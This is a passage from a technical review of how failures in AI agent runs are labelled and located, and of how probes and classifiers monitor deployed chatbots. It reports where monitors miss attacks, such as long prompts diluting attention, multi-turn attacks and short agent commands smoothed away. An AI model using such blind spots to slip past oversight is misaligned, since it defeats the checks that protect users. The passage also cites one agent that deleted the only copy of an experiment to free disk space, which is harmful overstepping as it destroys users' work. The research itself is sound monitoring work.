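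The researchers compared this with ten fixed splits, in which outlines took between 50% and 95% of the budget. No fixed split was best on all four image collections. Spending 90% on outlines was best for retinal scans but did poorly on underwater photographs. The best split also changed with the size of the budget. On PASCAL VOC, 95% was best at the start but fell below average once the budget exceeded 25,000 units, where one unit is the cost of an image label.

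The adaptive method usually came close to the best fixed split without being given that split in advance. It did worse on the underwater photographs after about 3,500 units. The Gaussian process assumes that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, which wasn't true of that collection.

The budget also leaves out the cost of the fully outlined test images needed to measure accuracy. PASCAL VOC has 1,449 of them, which would cost about 17,400 units at the same prices, as much as many of the training budgets in the experiment. A developer starting from nothing would have to pay for that test set before getting any recommendations from the method.

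Newer work lets annotators mix several kinds of mark. In *MixSIS* (2026), each object in an image can have a full outline, a box, a point or only an image label, and the paper suggests that compact objects may need only a point. But a mixture can do worse than one kind of mark alone. *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision* (2026) trains models to find edited regions in images. On images unlike the training data, scribbles alone scored 0.460, while a mixture with 75% scribbles scored 0.436. Such a mixture makes sense if the other marks are cheaper or already exist.

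### Choosing which bags to label and which to mark

Active selection uses the current model to help choose the next examples to annotate. For rare failures, choosing which bags to read saves the most time. In the example above, reading flagged runs cut the search time from 10,000 minutes per failure to 12.

The flagged runs mostly contain failures like those the classifier has already learned, so part of the budget should go to runs chosen at random from the unflagged ones. A reviewer who reads 30,000 of these without finding a failure can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged runs are faulty, but at a minute each, the reading takes 500 hours.

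Annotators should mark positive bags that differ from those already marked, because ten failures from the same agent pursuing the same plan may teach a model little more than one. *Vision techniques for anatomical structures in laparoscopic surgery* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods for selecting surgical images to annotate. One tracks how confident the model is about each class and selects the most informative images. The other, ALGES, uses the model's predictions and gradients to select images that are representative but different from one another. Both aim to get more accuracy from a limited number of outlines. Neither addresses the earlier problem of finding positive bags.

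### Models as fine annotators

A model can also supply the fine labels. After the rough outlining, Xu, Nasir and colleagues used CONCH, a model trained on tissue images and their captions, to classify tiles by whether they showed the diagnosed tumour. CONCH matched each tile to the closest name in a list of tumours and normal tissues.

Given only the name of the diagnosis, CONCH found 95% of the tiles inside the human outlines, but only 46% of the tiles it selected were inside them. A longer list of names raised precision from 46% to 68% but lowered recall from 95% to 74%. Agreement also varied between tumours, with an F1 of 0.80 for a neuroendocrine tumour and 0.39 for the most common type in the collection. Some of the disagreement comes from the rough outlines, which included harmless tissue. The researchers used the same outlines to choose the names, so the model still depended on human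 annotation.

When failures are rare, precision and recall against human marks are more informative than overall agreement, because a model that marks nothing matches the human annotation on almost every step.

A model with modest precision can still save time if a person checks its marks. Suppose it finds both faulty steps in a run and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones. At a minute per step, the person checks about 12 steps in 12 minutes, whereas marking the run unaided takes 30. But if the model has a recall of 74%, as CONCH does, the person never sees about a quarter of the faults, and those steps enter the training set labelled as harmless.

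### The cost of a test set

Since developers need fine labels for tuning and testing even when they train on coarse ones, the budget has to include them. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus m around an accuracy p, the number of marked positive bags is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

If a model finds the fault in about half of the positive bags, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points requires 385 positive bags. Marking the fault in all of them takes 193 hours at 30 minutes each. If the developer also has to find the positive bags by reading at random, the search adds about 640 hours at a prevalence of 1%, and about 64,000 hours, or 32 years of full-time work, at 1 in 10,000.

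Reading only the runs that the classifier flags would reduce that search to about 78 hours, but the result would measure accuracy only on flagged failures. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of bags. Having a second person mark every bag, to measure agreement between annotators, doubles the marking time to 385 hours.

The formula also assumes that the bags are independent. If the 385 positives came from 40 incidents, with several near-identical runs in each, the true margin could be close to the margin for 40 bags, about 15 points. A developer with money for only a few hundred marks should spread them over as many separate incidents as possible.

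## Rerunning failed AI runs to test where they went wrong

A developer can look for the fault in a failed AI run by experiment instead of paying someone to mark it. The developer restarts the run from a given step many times and counts how many of the continuations succeed. If the model succeeds half the time when restarted after step 11 but never when restarted after step 12, something went wrong at step 12. This takes a lot of computing but only needs outcome labels, which software can often produce.

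### Scoring steps with rollouts

Rollouts are continuations sampled from an intermediate point. If k of K rollouts after a step succeed, the step's score is k/K, an estimate of the model's chance of success from there. A simpler option is to label the step "good" if at least one rollout succeeds. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) labeled steps in mathematical solutions this way, counting a rollout as successful if it reached the right answer, and trained a process reward model on the labels.

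Such a score measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is right. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24, and the developer samples eight rollouts after each step.

| Step | Correct? | Rollouts that reach 408 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 | yes | 8 of 8 |
| 2. Write 17 × 20 = 350 | no | 6 of 8 |
| 3. Write 17 × 4 = 68 | yes | 6 of 8 |
| 4. Check step 2 and change 350 to 340 | yes | 8 of 8 |
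| 5. Add 340 and 68 to get 408 | yes | 8 of 8 |

Step 2 is wrong but scores 0.75, because the model usually corrects the error later. A rule that accepts any step with at least one successful rollout would label step 2 correct. On a hard problem, the same rule can label a sound opening step wrong, because the model can't finish the problem and all 8 rollouts fail.

Human annotators would mark step 2 as wrong whatever happened later. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected such judgements in a dataset called PRM800K. They trained one model on these step labels and another on whether final answers were correct, then used each to pick one solution from many candidates. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, and the other did so for 72%. The two models had learned from different solutions, so the gap may not be due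 to the labels alone.

Rollout labels are also noisy. With eight rollouts from a step, all eight will fail 17% of the time if the true chance of success is 20%, and at least one will succeed 34% of the time if it is 5%. When the true chance is near 50%, each step's measured success rate has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between consecutive steps has a standard error of 0.25. A long run has many such differences, so the largest measured drop may be due to chance.

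Jia and colleagues compared six methods, and Math-Shepherd was the worst at finding the first error. Their results don't show how much of this came from sampling noise and how much from repaired errors.

### Restarting a coding agent in the middle of a run

Rollouts are harder with agents because agents change things outside the model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't take back an email it has sent, so a developer can't simply return to an earlier step. For coding tasks, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by rebuilding the agent's working environment as it was at each step.

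Their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs in which automated tests decide whether a fix works. An agent driven by the language model Qwen3.6-27B attempted each of 150 tasks eight times, with up to 100 steps per attempt. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Shen and colleagues studied only failures on the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times. If an agent never solves a task, its chance of success is near zero from the start, and no step can lower it much.

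To restart a run from step 30, the researchers started a new software container, reran the first 30 steps, and checked that the outputs and changed files matched the record. About a quarter of the runs didn't replay exactly, often because a command printed random values. The researchers dropped those runs, which left 47 failed runs. The agent then received the original messages up to step 30 and continued with the 70 steps left in its budget.

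Shen and colleagues began with eight restarts at every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. They then narrowed the intervals with the largest drops and ran more restarts there, up to 32 on each side of a drop. This took an average of 331 restarts per run.

The drops in the agent's chance of success during a failed run add up to its chance at the start, if recoveries count as negative drops. A run that starts at 0.5 and loses 0.3 at one step loses 60% of its starting chance there. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. They define the point of no return as the earliest step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point they tested. Zero successes in 24 restarts is enough to meet this limit.

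In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Nine of 32 restarts from just after step 5 succeeded, but none of the 32 from just after step 6 did. At step 6 the agent only searched for a file, but it had decided to look for the bug in the wrong part of the program. It didn't state this diagnosis in full until step 17.

Most decisive steps looked harmless. About 81% of them only read something, and in 35 of the 47 runs the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit. So an annotator who looks for a bad edit or a failing test will often mark a step that came after the decisive one.

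### Where judges put the first mistake

Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) to read the 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones and name the first mistake. The models' instructions came from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

The two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs, so they hardly count as independent judges. Among pairs from different model generations, GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed most often, on 21 of the 57 runs, including some where both answered "no mistake". The GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs. They were told to count a step as an error only if it contributes to a wrong outcome, so these were false alarms.

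The four judges gave 188 answers on the failed runs, of which 162 named a step and 26 were "no mistake". Only 7 of the 188 matched the measured decisive step. For 107 of the 162 answers that named a step (66%), the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall at that step.

Some of this mismatch comes from the restarts themselves. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure repeatedly, it found the same decisive step only 28% of the time. A judge that always named the true step might match the measured one in only about 50 of 188 answers, though that is still far more than 7. With 16 restarts on each side of a labelled step, the standard error of the drop can be as high as 0.18, which can hide a small real drop. Also, 43 of the labels came after the point of no return, when the agent's chance of success was already too close to zero to fall much further.

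Even so, large drops at the labelled steps were rare. The 162 labels covered 95 different steps, and only four of those had a measured drop of 0.2 or more. Results were similar for a weaker agent driven by Qwen3.5-9B. At 63% of the labels, its chance of success didn't fall, and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step.

Shen and colleagues also had one software engineer label 40 of the runs. The engineer raised a false alarm on only one of ten successful runs, but at five of the ten labels tested, the chance of success didn't fall. In the Matplotlib run, the engineer marked step 20, which was 14 steps after the agent had lost its chance of success. Ten labels from one person are too few to show how human labels compare with models' labels.

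Most benchmarks for locating agent failures use labels that someone assigned by reading the transcript, so a method can score well by agreeing with the annotators about which step looks wrong. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model tested for comparison, agreed most with judges of other generations, but it came fourth when Shen and colleagues measured how much of the lost chance of success lay within one step of each method's answer. The GPT-6 judges did best on that measure but captured only 16% of the loss, compared with 4% for a random step.

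Restarting runs tests whether the labels are useful in practice. On the tasks studied, a random run succeeded 44% of the time. If a developer restarts a run as soon as a fresh attempt has a chance of success at least 10 points higher than continuing, the success rate rises to 57%. Restarting where a judge marks the failure instead lowers the success rate by 3 to 8 points, partly because the judges flag runs that would have succeeded.

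The 57% figure is optimistic because it holds only if the developer never restarts a run that was going to succeed. But when Shen and colleagues made 240 fresh attempts from their restart points, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing the original runs.

### Definitions of the faulty step

Researchers also disagree about what the faulty step is. Rahman and colleagues define the first mistake as the earliest step where the agent commits to something that is wrong given the evidence it had, and so leads the task off course. Passive reading doesn't count. Under this definition, the decisive step in the Matplotlib run may not be a mistake, unless the annotator counts the thought behind the search.

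Another run in the study by Shen and colleagues shows how much the definition matters. The agent was fixing a proxy failure in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. At step 24 it wrongly decided that a security change in Python had caused the failure, at step 25 it wrote a script to test that idea, and at step 35 it applied its fix.

| Definition | Step in this run |
|---|---|
| First mistake, according to the GPT-6 judges | 24 |
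| Largest drop in the chance of success | 25 |
| Point of no return | 29 |
| First mistake, according to the engineer | 29 |
| First mistake, according to GPT-5.5 and o3 | 35 |

Of the 16 restarts after step 24, 6 succeeded, compared with only 2 of the 24 after step 25. The GPT-6 judges were one step away from the largest drop in success rate, so a benchmark that requires an exact match would mark them wrong, as it would the judges that were ten steps away. The annotators chose steps 11 apart even though they applied the same definition of the first mistake.

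In Who&When, a widely used benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, a step is decisive if correcting it alone would have rescued the run, and the label marks the earliest such step. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that annotators can't check this, because they have neither a perfect replacement for the step nor a way to rerun what follows. Whether a step is decisive also depends on how good the replacement is. The right fix at step 35 of the Requests run might still rescue it, even though 15 of 16 restarts from that point failed, so the point of no return holds only for this agent with its remaining budget.

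Yeh and colleagues instead label every step containing an error that contributed to the failure and that the agent never corrected. This allows for failures caused by several errors together, but annotators still have to judge which errors contributed.

Which step to label should depend on the purpose. To save computing time, a developer needs to know when to abandon a run, so the point of no return is the useful label. For teaching an agent to avoid bad decisions, it is more useful to label the step where the agent adopted the wrong idea, even if it could still have recovered.

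### Runs that recover and runs that fail gradually

Agent runs can violate the standard assumption in two ways, because an agent can recover from a mistake and a run can fail without a single decisive mistake. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. This agreement is good, but it doesn't show that the marked step changed the outcome.

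Of the runs with a first mistake, 30.5% still solved the task. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up gradually. If both percentages cover the same runs, then for every 100 failed runs, 57 have a first mistake, and about 25 other runs made one but succeeded. The outcome label is then misleading about the steps in about 68 of these 125 runs, namely the 43 that failed gradually and the 25 that succeeded despite a mistake.

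Training on such labels causes the same two problems as training on the database labels for sentences. In the 43 gradual failures, it raises the score of some step even though annotators found no decisive mistake, and in the 25 recovered runs, it lowers the score of a step that was a mistake.

How often agents recover from a mistake depends on the kind of task. Software-engineering agents solved the task in 72% of the runs with a first mistake, and computer-use agents in only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test shows a coding agent that something is wrong and a passing test confirms the repair. In training data labelled by outcome, most first mistakes in coding runs will therefore be labelled as success.

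The restarts confirm that many failures are gradual. Shen and colleagues classify a failure as a cliff if one drop accounts for at least half of the total loss in the agent's chance of success, and as erosion otherwise. Of the 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. In one run on SymPy, a mathematics library, 6 of 8 restarts after step 5 succeeded, and the chance of success then declined over more than twenty steps. The largest drop made up only 20% of the loss, so labelling that step as the faulty one would be misleading.

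Mistakes also cluster. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Many later mistakes result from an earlier one, so a classifier that finds the most obvious error may have missed the one that caused it.

Recovery matters less if runs are labeled for harm instead of task failure. In one run, an agent deleted the only copy of a long experiment to free disk space, and the run still counted as solved. Later correct steps can't undo the deletion, so a run-level label for "the agent did something harmful" does fit the standard assumption, provided that each harmful act is visible in a single step. But task outcomes don't provide this label, and it is hard to collect automatically. A simple search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman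 and colleagues identified.

Rahman and colleagues used part of their annotated runs to build Traverse, a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a run. The best of six large language models found it in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. They also trained a much smaller model, Scout, on 1,904 runs with a label for every step, and report that it located first mistakes better than the large models. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This gain is evidence that Scout's scores are useful, but choosing a good run doesn't require finding the exact step where another run failed.

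### Learning to locate faults without step labels

Scout needed people to label every step of its training runs. Three methods from 2026 avoid this by learning from failed runs, successful runs or a signal left by a language model's training.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP, a method that learns only from failed runs. SOAP passes each step through an existing language model and averages the internal activations to get one vector per step. It then finds the main directions in which these vectors vary and keeps a band of neighbouring ones. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so ordinary steps tend to fit the band well. A step's score S is the reciprocal of its average squared component along the directions in the band, so steps that fit poorly score high.

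The consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. An agent may click the wrong link once and then produce a series of failed retries. SOAP therefore adds part of the later steps' scores to the earlier steps they depend on:

new score of step i = S_i + γB_i.

B_i is an average of the later steps' scores, weighted by how strongly each later step attends to step i in the language model. The setting γ controls the size of the correction. Suppose a wrong click at step 3 scores 0.5 and a failed retry at step 7, the last step, scores 0.8. If only step 7 attends to step 3 and γ is 0.6, step 3's score rises to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.98, and it ranks first as the suspected error.

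Yeh and colleagues' OAT instead learns only from successful runs. It also turns each step into a vector, then trains a small network to model how these vectors normally change over a run. In a failed run, the steps that differ most from the network's reconstruction get the highest scores. About 100 successful runs were enough for training. Since some successful runs contain repaired mistakes, OAT may learn to treat them as normal.

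Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared both methods on Who&When, using the language model Qwen3.5-9B to produce the vectors. The table shows how often each method's top choice was the step the annotators had marked. The short runs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 52.

| Method | Training data | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | none | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| OAT | successful runs | 16.7% | 10.1% |
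| StepFinder | failed runs with step labels, from other sources | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| Simple probe | Who&When runs with step labels | 43.9% | 20.7% |
| SOAP with random directions | none | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| SOAP | failed runs without step labels | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP did best, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used step labels to choose its settings. The labels came from 20% of the runs, about 25 short and 12 long, which they set aside for this purpose. The settings include the layer of the language model, γ and the band of directions, which has 210 options per layer.

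The version in the random-directions row uses nothing learned from failed runs, yet after tuning and the attention correction it was twice as accurate as OAT on short runs. OAT and StepFinder used the settings their own papers recommend, so much of SOAP's lead over them may come from the tuning labels. Learning from the failed runs added about 14 points on short runs and 9 on long ones, where a single test run changes accuracy by 3.4 points.

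The simple probe gives the fairest comparison between SOAP and step supervision, because it trained on the same labelled runs that SOAP used for tuning. SOAP beat it on both sets, which suggests that a developer with a dozen or two labelled runs should use them to tune SOAP instead of training a probe. This result doesn't show how SOAP would compare with a strong model trained on thousands of step labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues mention AgenTracer, which trains a language model on labelled and deliberately corrupted runs, but didn't include it in the comparison. StepFinder isn't a good substitute, since its training runs came from elsewhere.

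A more elaborate procedure that prompts GPT-5 several times reached 49.2% on the short runs, slightly ahead of SOAP, but only 16.1% on the long runs. All these figures measure agreement with annotators who chose the step by reading the run. Given the restart experiments, it is unclear how often an answer that matches the annotators' choice identifies the step that made the run fail.

Yeh and colleagues report better results for OAT because they let it name several steps. With three guesses per run on Who&When, it included the marked step 45% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for three random guesses. On 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, it reached an F1 of 0.435 against the researchers' own labels. GPT-5 reached 0.181, but two standard anomaly detectors that ignore the order of the steps reached 0.411, so modelling the sequence added little on this measure.

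Yeh and colleagues set the threshold behind that 0.435 without step labels. They used successful runs that OAT hadn't trained on and chose a value that about 20% of the steps exceed, so OAT would mark about 200 steps in a successful run of 1,000. It can help someone search a run that has already failed, but it would raise too many false alarms to be useful for detecting rare failures.

Oh and colleagues need no training runs at all. They compare two versions of a language model, one before and one after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. For an action a in a situation s, they define the progress advantage as

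A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)],

where π is the probability that the trained model gives the action, π_ref is the probability from the earlier version, and β is a constant from training. If the earlier version gives a command a probability of 0.10 and the trained model gives it 0.02, the logarithm is about −1.6. Training has made the command less likely, which suggests that it tends to lead to worse results.

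Oh and colleagues prove that, if training has reached its theoretical optimum, this ratio equals the true advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the model's average choice. Real training only approximates that optimum. They report that the method is nearly as accurate as a model trained specifically to locate failures. But they chose the rule for combining token scores into a step score separately for each task, and for locating failures that choice requires step labels.

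The method also needs the probabilities from both versions of a model, which companies rarely publish. The Who&When runs came from GPT-4o, for example, so a developer has to score them with an open model. The scores then show which actions the open model's training discouraged, but GPT-4o might have recovered from some of them.

In theory, the progress advantage is closely related to what Shen and colleagues measured. When an action always has the same effect, the drop in the chance of success at a step is the negative of the action's advantage. The two quantities differ in practice because the restarts measure one agent's chance of success with a limited number of steps left. If the progress advantage predicted the measured drops, developers could replace hundreds of restarts per run with two passes through a language model.

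## Safety classifiers built for deployed language models

A developer studying a few dozen failures can restart a run hundreds of times, but a company that offers a chatbot has to judge every response, usually while the model is still writing it. Most classifiers built for this job look for requests or answers about weapons, cyberattacks and similar subjects. Their developers often start from labels that each cover a whole prompt or a whole exchange (a user's message and the model's answer).

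### One label per exchange and a decision at every token

Chatbots display text as they write it, so a classifier that waits for the end of a response can only withdraw what the user has already read. Rerunning an ordinary classifier every few words is possible but takes a lot of computation. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team timed this approach by resubmitting the whole response so far after every 32 new tokens. For a response of 3,200 tokens, this means processing about 160,000 tokens, compared with 3,200 for a classifier that scores each token once as it appears.

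Such a classifier has to decide at each token from the text so far, so each instance is a prefix of the exchange, as in the work on mathematical solutions. The correct label for a prefix is whether anything harmful has appeared yet, which the label for the whole exchange doesn't record.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain the problem with copying an exchange's label to every token during training. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, the copied labels push every score in the shared opening towards 0.5. That score may be a fair forecast of how the exchange will end, but a classifier that acted on it would cut off harmless answers.

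Streaming also makes false alarms more likely, because one flag anywhere stops the response. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete responses. The classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless responses when it read them whole and about 21% when it judged every prefix, even though in the second case a response counted as flagged only after ten tokens had scored above 0.9.

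### Weighting the loss at each token

In a system from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, a probe monitors every exchange. The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the chatbot has already computed. They estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

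They train the probe on exchange labels in four steps:

1. The probe gives each token a logit, a raw score that can take any value. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 5 to 0.993 and a logit of −5 to 0.007.
2. At each position t, the program averages the logits of the last 16 tokens to get a smoothed logit z_t.
3. It computes the ordinary cross-entropy loss at every position, using the label of the whole exchange.
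4. It adds up these losses with weights w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ), where τ is a temperature, here set to 1.

The weights resemble those in softmax-weighted pooling, but they multiply the losses at individual positions instead of the scores. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues had used softmax weights to combine token scores into one score per text.

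Suppose a harmful exchange has 900 harmless positions, which the probe correctly gives a logit of −5, followed by 100 harmful ones with a logit of 5. If every position gets the exchange's harmful label and equal weight, the average loss is about 4.5, so training would raise the scores of the harmless positions. With the softmax weights, the harmless positions together have 0.04% of the weight and the loss is about 0.009, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring them as harmless.

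In a harmless exchange, the same weights greatly increase the loss from a brief false alarm. If one of 1,000 positions has a smoothed logit of 5 and the rest have −5, the weighted loss is about 4.8, compared with 0.01 for a plain average. The larger penalty suits streaming, where a single high score is enough to stop a response.

Smoothing over 16 tokens removes isolated spikes. If 15 tokens in the window have logits of −5, the remaining token needs a logit above 75 to bring the average above zero. Cunningham and colleagues expect real harm to leave evidence over many consecutive tokens. This is reasonable for a set of instructions but less so for a short command by an agent. If four tokens in the window have logits of 5 and the other 12 have logits of −5, the average is −2.5 and the probe does not flag the command. The command might still affect the activations of later tokens, so this arithmetic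 shows a risk, not a measured failure.

Like the pooling functions, the weighting can't separate harm from a topic that always accompanies it. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with.

The researchers measured misses on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information, and set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe that used all of the chatbot's layers let through a harmful answer in about 1.4% of attempts. Removing either the smoothing or the weights made the results worse, and removing both gave the worst results. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve the results further.

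In the test, an exchange counts as detected if the probe flags it at any point, even on the last line of a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring rule may understate how often harmful answers get through. The results are evidence that the probe recognises harmful exchanges, but they don't measure how accurately it locates the harm.

### Probes trained on short prompts and tested on long ones

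Google DeepMind faced a different problem because its probes check users' prompts instead of the model's output. The whole prompt is available before the probe classifies it, but prompts to Gemini can be about a million tokens long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and studied how the probes' performance changed as prompts grew longer.

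The researchers used 3,175 training examples, each with a single label, and 62% of them were attacks. The attack prompts were under 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, they surrounded a request with code from public repositories until the prompt was close to the maximum length. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of that length would give a witness rate of about 0.01%.

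Each probe reads the activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small network first converts the activation at token j into a shorter list of numbers, y_j. An attention probe then takes a weighted average over all tokens. MultiMax, the design that Kramár and colleagues propose, takes a maximum instead:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j).

Each "head" h has its own learned vector v_h, which determines what it responds to. Each head selects the token where its response is strongest, which can differ between heads, and the probe adds up the heads' results.

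Another new design slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest average. Kramár and colleagues also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The table shows how often each method flagged harmless prompts and how often it missed attacks.

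| Method | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
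| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention average in a ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Final AlphaEvolve design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks. This contradicts their statement that attention pooling "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts". The designs that over-trigger are those that take a hard maximum over the whole prompt.

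The misses occur because long prompts dilute the probe's attention. If the attention exponent of one decisive token is 8 higher than that of every other token, the decisive token receives 75% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000, because every other token still receives some weight. Training on short prompts does not push the probe to learn the larger gap that long prompts require.

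A hard maximum avoids dilution but, like max pooling, raises more false alarms on long inputs. If short prompts had 1,000 tokens and errors were independent, a 0.3% false-alarm rate on them would rise to 93% at 900,000 tokens. MultiMax flagged only 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, so its errors must be far from independent. The version with 20 heads came much closer to 93%. Kramár and colleagues found that results for hard-maximum designs varied widely between training runs, so the number of heads may not fully explain the difference.

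The sliding-window design uses attention to average evidence only within a window, so tokens outside the window can't dilute a harmful request. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 10 of 812 long harmless prompts, although all its training prompts were short. The AlphaEvolve design did about as well, but the search that produced it used some long prompts to choose between programs, so its results on long prompts are less independent.

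Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but took 22 times as much compute. Attention pooling can therefore find a small request in a huge prompt, and it had failed because its training data included no such prompts.

### Choosing a probe by one weighted score

Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much as missed attacks. The design mattered more than the starting point, but they could not statistically distinguish the best designs from one another.

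The weights given to different errors can hide a classifier's failure to locate rare content. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave missed attacks a fifth of their later weight, the ordinary attention probe missed 92% of the long attacks. Its weighted error was still 0.94%, close to the best result of 0.87%, so a developer who looked only at that score could have deployed it.

Attacks that developed over several turns of conversation were also difficult to detect. The sliding-window probe missed 26% of them, and the training set contained only 41 examples. The probe also flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which suggests that it relied partly on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of the multi-turn attacks (14%) but flagged more of the harmless conversations (20%).

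### Cascades and evidence from real traffic

A cascade uses a classifier that needs little compute for most cases and one that needs more for the rest. In the Google DeepMind version, a probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold and sends those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues report the lowest error when about 8% of cases go to the larger model, although an appendix to their paper gives the share as about 3%. The error was lower than for either classifier alone, but the confidence intervals overlap.

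The share also depends on the mix of prompts in the test set. Attacks and harmless security questions are much more common there than in ordinary use, so a company would have to measure the share again on its own traffic.

In Anthropic's cascade, when the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier evaluates the exchange, and the system combines both logits with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The probe's score alone can't cause a refusal, which helps when harms are rare, because most high scores will be false alarms. But the second classifier doesn't evaluate harmful exchanges that the probe scores below the threshold.

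Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, meaning its decisions didn't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% increase in refusals measured for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier system. The older figure represents about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations. Most of the improvement came before Anthropic added probes. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and two newer designs without probes refused 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe mainly reduced computation. The final system needed about an eighth as much as the more efficient design without a probe.

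Even if every refusal in the shadow deployment was a mistake, the system would have wrongly refused only 1 query in 2,000. The deployment doesn't measure how many of the refused queries were harmful or how many harmful ones got through, because nobody has labelled the traffic as a whole. Reviewers could look for misses among the 54,500 queries per million that the probe escalated and the system then passed, but they would also have to sample the other 945,000, which the probe didn't escalate.

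Google has also put probes based on its study into Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues report no error rates from that deployment. All the rates in the table come from test sets they assembled, and even the long harmless prompts are artificial combinations of real requests and public code.

### Token labels from rollouts and a judge

The Qwen Team took another route and turned response labels into token labels before training. Its streaming classifier, Stream Qwen3Guard, learns from pseudo-labels that the developers produce in four steps:

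1. They take a response already labelled unsafe or controversial and cut it off after each token in turn.
2. Several language models continue each prefix, and a classifier that reads complete responses judges the results. A prefix passes this test if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial.
3. A large language model reads the prefix alone and judges whether it is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
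4. The first token that meets both conditions becomes the boundary. It and all later tokens receive the label of the response, and the earlier tokens count as safe.

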